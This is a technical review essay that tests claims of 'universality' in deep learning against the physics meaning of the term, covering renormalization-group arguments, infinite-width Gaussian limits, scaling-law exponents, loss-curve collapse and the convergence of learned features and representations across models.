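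The theorem assumes that these fixed points exist, that the partition function (the sum or integral that normalizes the probabilities) stays constant, and that the correlation functions of the network's outputs are the same at the end of training as at the beginning. Training is gradient descent with noise that gradually dies away. The loss measures how far the outputs and weights are from their optimal values.

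The RG step in the theorem multiplies every component of x by the same factor, √c. The couplings change accordingly:

θ_r′ = c^r θ_r.

This is a rescaling without coarse-graining, since all N variables remain. Gong and Xia say that continuous data do not permit coarse-graining, but physicists routinely coarse-grain continuous fields by integrating out short-wavelength modes.

The assumption that the partition function stays constant then implies c = 1. Substituting √c·x for x in the integral shows that the step multiplies the partition function by c^(−N/2). For a single Gaussian variable, for example, c = 1/4 doubles both the width of the distribution and the partition function. With c = 1, no coupling changes, so every set of couplings is a fixed point, including the one the data started with. The corresponding condition is harmless in the Ising chain because summing over spins produces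 a separate factor A, which absorbs the change.

Without that assumption, all the couplings vanish if c tends to zero, and the final couplings depend on the initial ones if c tends to some other finite number. Neither case resembles the critical point of a magnet, which attracts systems with different microscopic details if each is at its critical temperature. Gong and Xia assume that nontrivial fixed points exist and leave calculating them to future work. In their earlier theorem for the Ising chain, the coupling flows to zero, which is also a trivial fixed point.

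The result for the network is also weaker than it sounds. Gong and Xia insert the last layer's outputs into the energy function of the data and choose the couplings that keep the partition function constant, rather than inferring the couplings from the distribution of the outputs. To make this possible, they add a function of training time, g(t), whose limit they define using the fixed-point couplings. With only one coupling, this definition alone produces the result. If they had written 7 in place of the fixed-point value in g(t), the same steps would have proved that the coupling tends to 7. With several couplings, the assumption about correlation functions supplies the remaining equations. That assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion, since the proof relies on the fact that these functions determine the couplings.

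Gong and Xia note that their conclusion does not depend on the structure of the network. It does not depend on the labels either, because any set of target outputs can define the optimum. A network trained to reproduce random labels would satisfy the theorem just as well as one that had learned to recognize something in its input.

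## Testing claims that numbers are universal

Few systems have a known flow to compare a network with, so researchers often point to agreement between networks instead. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, count "universal phenomena" among five signs that such a theory is emerging. They apply the term to architectures that perform equally well, to data sets with similar statistics, and to networks with similar internal representations. In one example, image generators with quite different architectures produce nearly identical images from the same starting noise.

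They treat such agreement as a hint that a simple explanation may exist. That is a sensible guide for research, but in physics the word "universality" already includes the explanation. In a footnote they compare universality in deep learning both to the RG and to convergent evolution, in which species facing similar problems arrive at similar solutions. If networks agree because they solve similar problems, as in convergent evolution, the agreement should end when the problems differ. If they agree because they share an RG fixed point, their differences should also shrink at definite rates as the scale changes.

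### What a literal claim has to state

A literal claim of universality should specify which details can vary, which quantity stays the same, and which limit theorem or fixed point explains why. For example, the exponent β stays near 0.33 across uniaxial magnets and fluids because the critical fixed point of the three-dimensional Ising model governs them all. The claim that "neural scaling is universal" is incomplete because it doesn't specify whether the exponent or only the power-law form stays the same, or whether this holds for a new architecture, a new data set, or both.

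A limit theorem is as useful as a fixed point for testing whether a number is universal, because it also identifies which details don't affect the number and when the number should differ between systems.

The universal approximation theorem states that a network with one hidden layer and a suitable nonlinearity can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like, if the layer is wide enough. "Universal" here describes the range of functions that networks can represent. It does not imply that two networks have any number in common, or that training will find the right weights. A sufficiently fine lookup table can also approximate any such function. Simon and colleagues consider it apparent that deep networks are expressive enough, and regard the selection of a good function from so many as the open question.

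### Random weights in the limit of infinite width

Golikov and Yang (2022) write in *Non-Gaussian Tensor Programs* that the simplest example of universality is that the average of many independent copies of a random variable approaches the variable's mean, whatever the distribution. By the central limit theorem, the fluctuations around the mean also become Gaussian if the variance is finite. Together, these facts explain why very wide random networks behave alike.

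Hanin (2021), in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, proved a general version for fully connected networks. The assumptions are:

- The depth and the numbers of inputs and outputs stay fixed while the hidden layers become infinitely wide.
- Each weight is √(C/n) times an independent draw from one distribution, where n is the width of the layer below and C is a constant. The distribution has mean 0, variance 1 and finite higher moments.
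- The biases are Gaussian.
- The slope of the nonlinearity grows no faster than some power of its input.

Under these conditions the network's output converges to a Gaussian process. Weights that each equal +√(C/n) or −√(C/n) give the same layer-to-layer recursion as Gaussian weights.

The proof holds one layer's activations fixed. Each unit's input in the next layer is then a sum of many independent terms, so it is nearly Gaussian. Its variance depends on the average squared activation in the layer below, which hardly fluctuates when that layer is wide. Most of the work is showing that this average also hardly fluctuates in deeper layers, where the units are slightly correlated because they share inputs.

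Under the theorem, the limit still depends on the distribution of the first-layer weights, because each first-layer unit sums only as many terms as there are inputs, and this number stays fixed. An example is a network with a single input x = 1, one hidden layer with tanh units, C = 1 and no biases. If the first-layer weights are +1 or −1, every hidden activation is ±0.76, and the output variance is 0.58. If they are Gaussian with the same variance, the output variance is 0.39. Both outputs are Gaussian in the limit, but with different covariances, which Hanin describes as "not universal". Biases can make even the limiting output non-Gaussian. If the output unit had a bias of +1 or −1, the output distribution would have two peaks at any width, because a single bias does not average out.

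Hanin's proof uses no RG flow, although the central limit theorem can be written as one. Each step of that flow adds two independent copies of a random variable and divides the sum by √2, which multiplies the cumulant of order k by 2^(1−k/2). The first two cumulants are the mean and the variance, and all higher ones vanish for a Gaussian. The mean therefore grows by a factor of 1.41, the variance stays the same, the third cumulant shrinks to 0.71 of its value and the fourth to half. The Gaussian with mean zero is a fixed point, the mean is an RG-relevant perturbation, and the higher cumulants are RG-irrelevant. This matches the assumptions of Hanin's theorem, which set the mean to zero, fix the variance, and otherwise require only finite moments. But the scale in this flow is the number of terms in a sum, and the flow does not pass from layer to layer or coarse-grain the network's input.

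*Quantitative Gaussian-Process Limits of Tensor Programs* (Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan, 2026) bounds the distance between a random finite-width network and its Gaussian limit by a constant divided by the square root of the width. Making the network 100 times wider therefore makes the bound 10 times smaller. Tensor programs are sequences of elementary operations, such as multiplication by a random matrix, that can express many architectures, so the result extends beyond fully connected networks. Golikov and Yang use the same framework to determine in general when the distribution of the initial weights affects the limit.

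### Gaussian equivalence

A related result applies to random-features models, in which the first layer keeps its random weights and passes features to a trained output layer. Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, proved that such a model asymptotically has the same error on training data and on new data as a linear model with Gaussian features, provided the two sets of features have matching covariances. In the usual setting, the inputs are Gaussian, and the numbers of examples, features and input components all grow in proportion.

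The feature tanh z shows what the replacement involves. Here z = w·x is the input to a unit with random weights w, and we can take it to have variance 1. The best linear approximation to tanh z is 0.606z. The remainder is uncorrelated with z and has a variance of 0.027. In the equivalent model, Gaussian noise takes the place of the remainder:

tanh z → 0.606 z + 0.166 g,

with an independent g for every unit. Any other odd nonlinearity with the same two constants leads to the same errors.

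The input determines the remainder exactly, but the remainder can look like noise because there are too few examples to learn it. Its largest part is cubic in the input. With 1,000 input components there are about 170 million different cubic terms, but only thousands of examples. The remainders of different units are also almost uncorrelated. Two random weight vectors in 1,000 dimensions typically have a correlation of about 0.03, and the correlation between the cubic parts is the cube of this, about 0.00003.

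Hu and Lu's proof follows Lindeberg's method for the central limit theorem. It replaces the nonlinear feature vectors with Gaussian ones, one training example at a time, and shows that the accumulated change in the errors vanishes in the limit. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) describes a shorter route for ridge regression. The errors there depend only on certain traces of the feature matrix, so Gaussian equivalence follows from the universality of random-matrix spectra. Classification has no closed-form solution and needed separate proofs.

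Gaussian equivalence can fail for random features even when the first layer is untrained. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) concerns non-universal behaviour under quadratic scaling, where the number of examples grows as the square of the input dimension. That is enough data to learn quadratic terms, so these terms can no longer be treated as noise. *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (2024), by Mai and Liao, concerns another failure that occurs with a particular kind of structured data.

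### How one large gradient step breaks the equivalence

Suppose now that the first layer takes a single gradient step before we fit the output weights. The step moves the weights of all units along nearly the same direction v, by an amount c_i for unit i. With s = v·x and a general nonlinearity σ, the feature becomes

σ(w_i·x + c_i s) = σ(w_i·x) + c_i s σ′(w_i·x) + ½ c_i² s² σ″(w_i·x) + …

If σ″ does not average to zero, the same quadratic function s² now appears in every feature.

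The shared term can be tiny in each feature and still be easy for the output layer to read. Suppose s² accounts for 1 per cent of the variance of each of 1,000 features, and the rest is independent from one feature to the next. In the average over all features, s² then accounts for 91 per cent of the variance.

Gaussian features with matching covariances cannot reproduce the trained network's quadratic term. If s is a standard Gaussian, s and s² − 1 are uncorrelated, even though s determines s² − 1. Jointly Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so the Gaussian features would replace the quadratic term with a random number unrelated to the input. They therefore could not be used to learn a target that contains s², although the trained network could learn it.

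*A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step* (2023) proves that the equivalence fails after a large step and shows how to repair it. Replacing the trained features with the untrained ones plus a small number of "spikes" (strong shared patterns like s²) leaves the training and test errors unchanged, and the untrained part still obeys Gaussian equivalence. The number of spikes depends on the size of the step. The network still learns no nonlinear function with one spike, but it learns the quadratic part of the target with two. The spikes, which the Gaussian model cannot replace, therefore contain what the first layer has learned.

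Some kinds of universality survive feature learning. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023), by Yang and Littwin, derives infinite-width limits for whole training runs with a fixed number of steps. These include the lazy regime and, with weights and learning rates scaled differently, a limit in which the features evolve. The theorem underlying both also covers non-Gaussian hidden weight matrices, provided that their entries are independent, with mean zero, variance 1/n and suitably bounded higher moments, and that the functions involved are smoother than the Gaussian case requires. A wide network can therefore learn features while remaining insensitive to the distribution of its initial hidden weights, although the stronger claim that only the covariances of the features matter fails.

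### What sets the exponent of a scaling law

The exponents of neural scaling laws are the most familiar numbers in deep learning that people claim are universal. Within one family of architectures, the loss on new data falls roughly as a power of the amount of data, the number of parameters, or the compute used in training. Some such exponents follow from general arguments. For any distribution with finite variance, the error of an average over P independent measurements falls as P^(−1/2), and its square as P^(−1). The bound of Agazzi and colleagues contains the same exponent, with the width in place of P. The central limit theorem explains why these exponents are literally universal.

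Other exponents depend on the data, even when the same argument predicts them. Suppose P training examples evenly fill a region of d dimensions. Neighbouring examples are then about P^(−1/d) apart. If we predict each new label by copying the nearest example's label, and the target is smooth, the squared error falls as P^(−2/d). Halving the error then takes twice as much data in two dimensions, and about 1,000 times as much in 20.

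The kernel's spectrum can play the part of the dimension. In the theory of Peraza Coppola and colleagues, the exponent for the bias part of the loss is β/(1+α), so it depends on the spectrum through α and on the target through β. Doubling β doubles it. The type of data and the architecture together determine α. So although networks in this theory approach a Gaussian process as the data grow, that shared form of the limit does not give them a shared exponent. (The nearest physical counterpart is a magnet with long-range forces, whose exponents can depend on how quickly the forces weaken with distance.)

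Researchers have not settled which of these factors sets the exponents of large models. Simon and colleagues report a widespread belief that structure in the data is the main cause. Proposed mechanisms include the dimension of the data and power laws hidden in the task. Simon and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Barkeshli and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues as evidence that the exponents may depend on architecture and optimizer. Peraza Coppola and colleagues, however, see a hint of universality in how robust scaling laws are to such changes. Both can be true, since changing the architecture may shift an exponent too little to notice over the available range.

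Feature learning can also change an exponent. Peraza Coppola and colleagues cite a study of two-layer linear networks in which feature learning changed the exponent for training time when the target had a heavy tail (β < 0). The Gaussian fixed point in their own analysis becomes unstable when β < 0, which is consistent with that result.

According to Simon and colleagues, no theory can yet reliably predict scaling-law exponents in realistic settings from properties of the data and the architecture. They regard such a prediction as the decisive test for any explanation of scaling laws. It would also be the best evidence for universality, because it would specify which changes should leave an exponent unchanged.

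### A straight line without a power law

A straight line on log-log axes is weak evidence of a power law, particularly after subtracting a fitted constant. The usual fit to a loss curve is L₀ + aP^(−b), where P is the number of training examples and L₀ is the irreducible loss that no amount of data can remove. Suppose the true loss is 40/ln P, which is not a power law and has no irreducible part. Fitting the formula to the losses at 1 million, 10 million and 100 million examples gives L₀ = 1.24, a = 9.3 and b = 0.125.

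| Examples | True loss | Fitted power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 2.895 | 2.895 |
| 10⁷ | 2.482 | 2.482 |
| 10⁸ | 2.171 | 2.171 |
| 10⁹ | 1.930 | 1.939 |
| 10¹² | 1.448 | 1.535 |
| 10¹⁴ | 1.241 | 1.406 |

With L₀ subtracted, the first three points lie exactly on a straight line, and the fit predicts the fourth to within half a per cent. The fitted exponent of 0.125 holds only over this range, though a researcher with these four measurements could reasonably report it. At 10¹⁴ examples, the true loss reaches the supposed floor and continues to fall.

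Even an exact power law need not come from a fixed point. Suppose a model only memorizes facts, and the k-th most common fact appears with a frequency proportional to 1/k². After P examples, the model has probably seen the facts whose frequency exceeds 1/P, which are roughly the first √P. The remaining facts have a total frequency of about 1/√P, so the error falls as P^(−1/2). If the frequencies fell as 1/k³ instead, the error would fall as P^(−2/3). The power law in the error comes from the power law in the data, without any coarse-graining by the model.

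### Loss curves that collapse

A whole curve contains more information than an exponent. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, compared how the loss falls during training in models of different sizes. They trained small transformers, with about 10 to 80 million parameters, to predict image pixels or chess moves, and simpler networks on an artificial regression task.

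Each model size p has a compute-optimal training length t*(p), the one at which this size gives the lowest loss for the compute spent. Qiu and colleagues estimated it as a power of p and called the power the data exponent. They then rescaled each loss curve L as

ℓ(x) = [L(x t*) − L₀] / [L(t*) − L₀],

where x is the completed fraction of training. The rescaled curves for different sizes nearly coincided.

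Qiu and colleagues judged how closely the ℓ(x) curves matched by comparing two relative spreads. The collapse deviation is the spread of ℓ(x) across model sizes and random seeds, and the noise floor is the spread of L − L₀ across seeds for a single model size. With a constant learning rate, the two were similar for most of training, so differences between sizes added little to the random variation. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the collapse deviation fell below the noise floor, in some cases for the whole second half of training. They call this supercollapse.

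The agreement can be better than the noise between seeds because each run is rescaled by its own final loss. Suppose an unlucky run has a reducible loss (L − L₀) 2 per cent above average at the end of training and 1.9 per cent above average shortly before. Dividing by the run's own final loss cancels most of the deviation common to both moments and leaves 0.1 per cent. Only the noise that accumulates between the two moments remains, and a decaying learning rate keeps that small. Dividing by the average final loss over seeds instead would have removed the advantage over the noise floor.

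The collapse can also fail, which makes it useful as a diagnostic:

- Subtracting a constant far from the fitted L₀ destroyed it for the image data.
- Using the same learning rate at every width, rather than adjusting it to the width, destroyed it in the regression task. The mismatch was visible even between small models whose final losses were virtually identical.
- For chess, raising the data exponent from the estimated optimum of 1.02 to 1.2 pulled the curves apart.

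When Qiu and colleagues increased the depth instead of the width, the curves collapsed fairly well, but with a small shift that they could not definitely attribute to finite size.

### Two exact collapses with different exponents

For a constant learning rate, Qiu and colleagues explain the collapse by a formula that fits their image data well,

L = L₀ + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν),

in suitable units, with t the number of training tokens. Compute is proportional to the product tp. Minimizing the loss at fixed compute gives μt^(−μ) = νp^(−ν), so the two terms keep a constant ratio as the models grow. With r = ν/μ, the rescaled curve is

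ℓ(x) = (r x^(−μ) + 1)/(r + 1),

which does not contain p. The collapse is exact for any positive exponents.

Two invented families of models illustrate this. Both have μ = 0.5, but ν is 0.5 in family A and 1 in family B. The table gives their reducible loss after a quarter of training and at the end.

| Family | Size p | Training length t* | Loss at x = ¼ | Final loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
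| A | 100 | 100 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.50 |
| A | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.50 |
| B | 10 | 25 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.67 |
| B | 100 | 2,500 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 1.67 |

Each family collapses perfectly onto its own curve, but the best loss falls with compute as C^(−1/4) in family A and C^(−1/3) in family B. Collapse within each family is therefore no evidence that the two share exponents, let alone a fixed point.

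The example also reproduces the failures. If we leave an excess of 0.05 in the losses of family A, the ratios become 1.40 and 1.14. If we train its models for p^1.2 tokens instead of p, the ratios become 1.39 and 1.28, and the larger model has the lower curve, as in the chess experiment.

When the learning rate decays, the loss curves don't follow this formula, so the collapse needs a further explanation. Qiu and colleagues propose a model in which gradient noise raises the loss in proportion to the learning rate and the variance of the gradient. They measured this variance and found that its ratio to the reducible loss depends on x but hardly on the model's size. Changing the schedule therefore multiplies the curves of all sizes by nearly the same factor at each x, so curves that coincided before still coincide. One fitted constant, 0.21, was enough to predict the image models' losses across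 schedules, sizes and training lengths.

### Data collapse at a critical point

Physicists collapse curves too. Near the critical temperature, the magnetization m of an Ising lattice of side N depends on the relative temperature deviation t as

m = N^(−β/ν) f(t N^(1/ν)).

In two dimensions, β/ν is 1/8 and ν is 1. To compare a lattice with one twice as wide, physicists multiply the wider lattice's t by 2 and its m by 2^(1/8), or about 1.09. This scaling form follows from the RG fixed point. The exponents are the same for square and triangular lattices, so a physicist can take them from one lattice and test them on the other.

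Qiu and colleagues hold fewer quantities fixed. They fit L₀ and the data exponent for each task, and they rescale each run's curve vertically using its final loss, so all the curves pass through 1 at the end of training by construction. Part of the agreement just before the end is also automatic. They prove that if the best loss falls with compute as a power law, all the rescaled curves have the same slope at x = 1, although the proof does not cover schedules in which the learning rate reaches zero. The informative part of the collapse is the agreement earlier in training.

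The curves also depend on the data set, the architecture and the learning-rate schedule. Qiu and colleagues compare this to how a lattice's topology can change its magnetization curve. But changing the shape of a magnet's boundary changes the function f without changing β and ν, and nobody has shown that μ and ν in the loss formula stay the same when the data or architecture changes. Their experiments show that the rescaled curve is insensitive to model size within one well-configured family. They take the power laws as given and suggest that starting from the collapse might lead to a deeper theory, much as the RG came to explain both universality and its power laws in physics.

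Such a theory would have to predict how the collapse becomes exact. If the loss contains more than two power-law terms, the rescaled curves of compute-optimal models differ by an amount that shrinks as p^(−ε), where p is the number of parameters and ε measures how much faster the next term falls than the leading ones. This resembles the corrections from RG-irrelevant perturbations in a magnet, whose exponents are also the same for different materials. One could therefore measure ε for different architectures and check whether the values agree. The existing range of model sizes is too narrow for this test, because with ε = 0.2, going from 10 to 80 million parameters would reduce the mismatch by only a third.

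## Testing claims that features are universal

In interpretability, "universality" means that separately trained networks learn the same features, or the same circuits, which are groups of features and the weights that connect them. In 2015, before the term was in use, Li and colleagues studied what they called convergent learning by comparing networks with different random starting weights. According to *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024), the networks learned the same low-dimensional subspaces of activations but not the same individual directions within them. In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed, as one of three speculative claims about neural networks, that analogous features and circuits form in many different models. Their evidence included curve detectors in the early layers of many vision models. If the claim holds, researchers could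 compile a periodic table of circuits and look up the parts of each new model in it.

### One family of algorithms, different members

Small networks allow the cleanest test because researchers can work out the whole algorithm a network has learned. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to combine two elements of a mathematical group, such as two numbers under addition modulo 113. They studied seven groups and two architectures, with four random seeds for each group.

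For addition modulo 113, the network turns each number a into a rotation through the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number. Performing two rotations in a row adds their angles. The network then gives every candidate answer c the score

2 cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which is highest when c is correct. Because 113 is prime, any k from 1 to 56 works. With a single k, the correct answer scores 2 and the closest wrong answer scores 1.997, so it helps to add the scores for several values of k.

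In other groups, larger matrices take the place of rotations, and each group has a fixed list of basic sets of matrices. Every network Chughtai and colleagues examined used this algorithm, but which sets a network learned depended on its random seed. When they trained 50 networks on the permutations of five objects, most often a network learned two sets, typically a one-dimensional set, which records only whether a permutation is even or odd, and a four-dimensional one. Some networks learned more, and none learned the six-dimensional set. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that "weak" universality holds, since the networks share a family of solutions, but "strong" universality fails, since they don't share specific features.

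A random choice does not by itself count against the physics reading. A magnet that cools below its critical temperature also settles at random with its spins mostly up or mostly down. Physicists disregard this difference because a symmetry connects the two outcomes. A symmetry also connects values of k in modular addition. Relabelling every number as its double, for example, turns one value of k into another without changing the rule of addition. But no relabelling turns a one-dimensional item into a four-dimensional one, or two learned items into three. The starting weights therefore leave a real difference in the finished networks, whereas an RG-irrelevant difference would have faded.

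The mathematics of the group limits the available solutions, which can also explain the shared part without a fixed point. Networks may not agree even this much on other tasks. Gurnee and colleagues cite studies in which small networks found several different algorithms for the same problem.

### Neurons that recur across seeds

Gurnee and colleagues looked for individual neurons that recur across language models. They compared five copies of GPT-2 medium with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds, a setup that favoured finding matches. They recorded neuron activations on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For each of the 98,304 neurons in one copy, they then found the neuron in each other copy whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

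A high correlation between neurons in two models is not enough to show that a neuron is universal, because two layers can contain the same information without having any neurons in common. Suppose that two neurons in one model respond to independent features p and q of equal variance, while two neurons in another respond to (p + q)/√2 and (p − q)/√2. The best correlation between neurons is still 0.71. Gurnee and colleagues set a baseline by replacing the neurons in each layer of the other models with random mixtures of them and finding the best correlation again. They counted a neuron as universal if its average correlation exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5.

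Only 1,253 neurons, or 1.3 per cent, passed. The share was similar in another model, Pythia-160M, and was 4.2 per cent in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary, but the neurons that passed it were also unusual in being mostly inactive and having large weights. They usually had a recognizable role, such as responding to words that begin with a certain letter, to a comma just before the current word, or to medical text.

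*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five models through training and found that more than 80 per cent of universal neurons were still universal at later stages. Disabling these few neurons significantly increased the loss.

### Dictionaries that differ between seeds

If a network spreads a feature over many neurons, comparing single neurons will miss it. Many researchers hoped the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders would recover such features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 dictionary entries, on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed.

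The order of the entries is arbitrary, so they used a standard algorithm to pair each entry in one dictionary with exactly one entry in the other, making the average similarity as high as possible. Each entry has two directions, one for detecting the feature and one for writing it back. An entry counted as shared if both directions led to the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. For comparison, if all directions were random in this layer's 768 dimensions, the best match among 32,768 would have a cosine of about 0.15. (Real activations fill the space unevenly, which raises the chance level somewhat.)

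Only 42 per cent of the entries were shared. For a larger dictionary of 131,000 entries, trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. When dictionaries were trained on the smaller model from nine seeds, about 35 per cent of the entries in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the others. Many of these entries had clear interpretations, so a single run misses meaningful features. The overlap decreased with dictionary size and increased with longer training. It was also higher for an older type of autoencoder. Earlier studies of that type, using smaller dictionaries, had reported more than 90 per cent overlap.

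Both dictionaries describe the same network, so their disagreement means that the method does not determine a unique list of features. It is not evidence that networks differ. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local optima of the training loss.

Part of the disagreement may be superficial. Suppose a network represents something in a plane, such as the days of the week around a circle. One autoencoder could describe the plane with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with directions at 60, 180 and 300. The closest directions from the two sets have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so all six count as unshared although both sets describe the same plane. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, demonstrated this effect in a synthetic model. In real language models, they found that entries recurring across seeds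 carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable entries mattered little individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

### Comparing whole representations

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the best-known claim of convergence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that networks trained on different data and with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. To compare two networks, they use kernels, which describe how similar each network treats pairs of inputs as being, rather than individual features.

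Huh and colleagues mainly compare networks by their mutual nearest neighbours. For each input, they list the k other inputs that each network represents most similarly, then calculate the fraction that the two lists share. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks were more similar to one another by this measure. To compare vision with language, they gave pictures from Wikipedia to a vision model and the captions to a language model. Language models that predicted text better were also more similar to vision models.

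The highest score between vision and language was 0.16, where 1 means identical lists. Two unrelated networks would score k/(n − 1) on average, or 0.01 for k = 10 and n = 1,024. On average, then, a picture and its caption shared 1.6 of their ten neighbours, compared with 0.1 expected by chance. The relationship is clearly real, but most neighbours differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a substantial difference.

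Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses the numerical similarities of all pairs of inputs. Let X and Y be the two networks' activations, with one row per input, after subtracting each unit's average. The linear version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Its chance level depends on the width of the network. If X and Y consist of independent Gaussian noise with d units each, the expected value is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated representations of width 1,024 would score 0.5, and two of width 8,192 would score 0.89. The units of real networks are correlated, which lowers these numbers, but wider networks still look more alike for no good reason.

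### What remains after calibration

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies this problem and a second one. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances for a high score, and two 48-layer models give 2,304.

To correct for this, they shuffle the pairing of pictures and captions, repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers, and find the score τ that shuffled data exceed only 5 per cent of the time. For a raw score s, the calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. If τ is 0.5, for example, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

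Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. However, the remaining correlation of 0.45 is weak evidence for global convergence.

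*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest network of links that connects all the inputs. The score is the fraction of links that two models' trees share. After calibration, this score also increased with model size, and its rank correlation with the neighbour score across the 204 pairs was 0.968.

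The two measures are less independent than this suggests. The minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of the tree's links are these local ones. The result is therefore only modest evidence of global agreement.

You and colleagues also tested distances by giving each shared link less weight if its length differed between the two models. When a 10 per cent difference reduced a link's weight to about 0.4, the scores fell to between 35 and 39 per cent of their original values. Some decline is inevitable with a stricter criterion, but the increase with model size also flattened for both the local and the global measure, which is more informative.

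| Measure | What it ignores | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Best neuron correlation (Gurnee and colleagues) | Features spread over several neurons | Measured with random mixtures of neurons |
| Matched dictionary entries (Paulo and Belrose) | Different descriptions of the same subspace | Cosine of about 0.15 for random directions |
| Linear CKA | Rotations and overall size; insensitive to low-variance directions | About d/(n + d) for independent noise |
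| Mutual nearest neighbours | All distances, and all but the k nearest inputs | k/(n − 1), or 0.01 here |
| Shared spanning-tree links (You and colleagues) | All distances, and all links outside the trees | 2/n, or 0.002 here |

These measures all depend on the data as well as the networks. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation comes from both a model and its input data, so the model's capacity is unlikely to fully explain an alignment score.

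In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) compare how activations affect the output in different language models. For each word, they calculate the direction in a layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They then compare the angles between these directions across models, using a version of CKA that corrects for chance. Among 23 models from five families, models from different families scored 0.78 on average in late layers, compared with 0.002 when they shuffled the words.

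This is strong global agreement, but it doesn't contradict Gröger and colleagues, who compared language with vision and asked whether agreement grows with capability. In Murphy and Brostow's data, agreement grew with model size up to about one billion parameters and then levelled off.

### Explanations that need no fixed point

The studies of neurons and dictionaries varied only the seed, so the shared architecture, data and objective could account for what their networks or dictionaries had in common. Chughtai and colleagues also varied the architecture. Huh and colleagues varied almost everything, but not one factor at a time, and they note that researchers' shared preferences and hardware may push models towards similar designs.

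Some experiments separate the factors. Murphy and Brostow reset the internal layers of ten models to random weights and kept only the trained output vectors for each word. The agreement was still 0.57, because residual connections carry these vectors back through untrained layers, so architecture and output vocabulary account for much of the 0.78 agreement. When they instead removed what simple word co-occurrence statistics could predict, 0.72 remained, so those statistics don't fully explain the agreement either.

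Agreement between models also depends on the training objective. Huh and colleagues found that vision models trained with captions agreed less with language models after further training to classify photographs. In Murphy and Brostow's tests, image classifiers that had never seen text agreed with language models on the directions for their class names, while vision models trained without labels or text did not.

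Huh and colleagues offer a mechanism that combines data and objective. Consider a network that learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. At the optimum, its kernel is

K(a, b) = ln [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

plus a constant, where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If two things occur together four times as often as they would by chance, K is ln 4, or 1.39. The result is the same for pictures and for sentences if every event in the world corresponds to exactly one picture and exactly one sentence.

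This argument comes close to meeting the standard for a literal claim of universality. It specifies what can vary (the type of data, and any architecture that reaches the optimum), what stays the same (the kernel) and why. It also predicts that agreement ends where captions leave out what pictures show. Huh and colleagues found better agreement with more detailed captions, which is consistent with this prediction.

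However, the mechanism is quite unlike an RG fixed point, near which microscopic differences fade. The kernel K retains every detail of the co-occurrence statistics, so different statistics would produce a different kernel.

Huh and colleagues also suggest that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, that larger models are better at finding an optimum if there is one, and that training favours simple solutions. Simon and colleagues list proven cases in which networks agree for other reasons. For random features, the law of large numbers makes the kernels of wide networks agree. In deep linear networks, the bias of stochastic gradient descent produces the agreement. These causes all fit the comparison with convergent evolution better than the comparison with a magnet.

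### Convergence as loss of microscopic detail

A physicist could accept these findings and still see a resemblance to renormalization. Two magnets at the critical point have the same large-scale statistics even though their individual spins differ, so the physicist would not be surprised if few neurons matched between two networks.

The coarse structure of networks seems more reproducible than the fine structure. Subspaces recur even where individual directions do not, and small dictionaries agree better than large ones. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped tokens according to how a model's components respond to small changes in the data. The map's overall shape was very similar across four seeds, but its details differed for unknown reasons. If agreement between architectures also improves with size, the seed and the architecture look like microscopic details that matter less as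 scale increases.

The comparison is weak because "scale" means different things in the two fields. An RG step describes the same system more coarsely, whereas increasing a model's parameter count is more like enlarging a lattice. A model with ten billion parameters is not a coarse-grained version of one with a billion. As a lattice grows, the effects of RG-irrelevant differences shrink at a definite rate, whatever the material.

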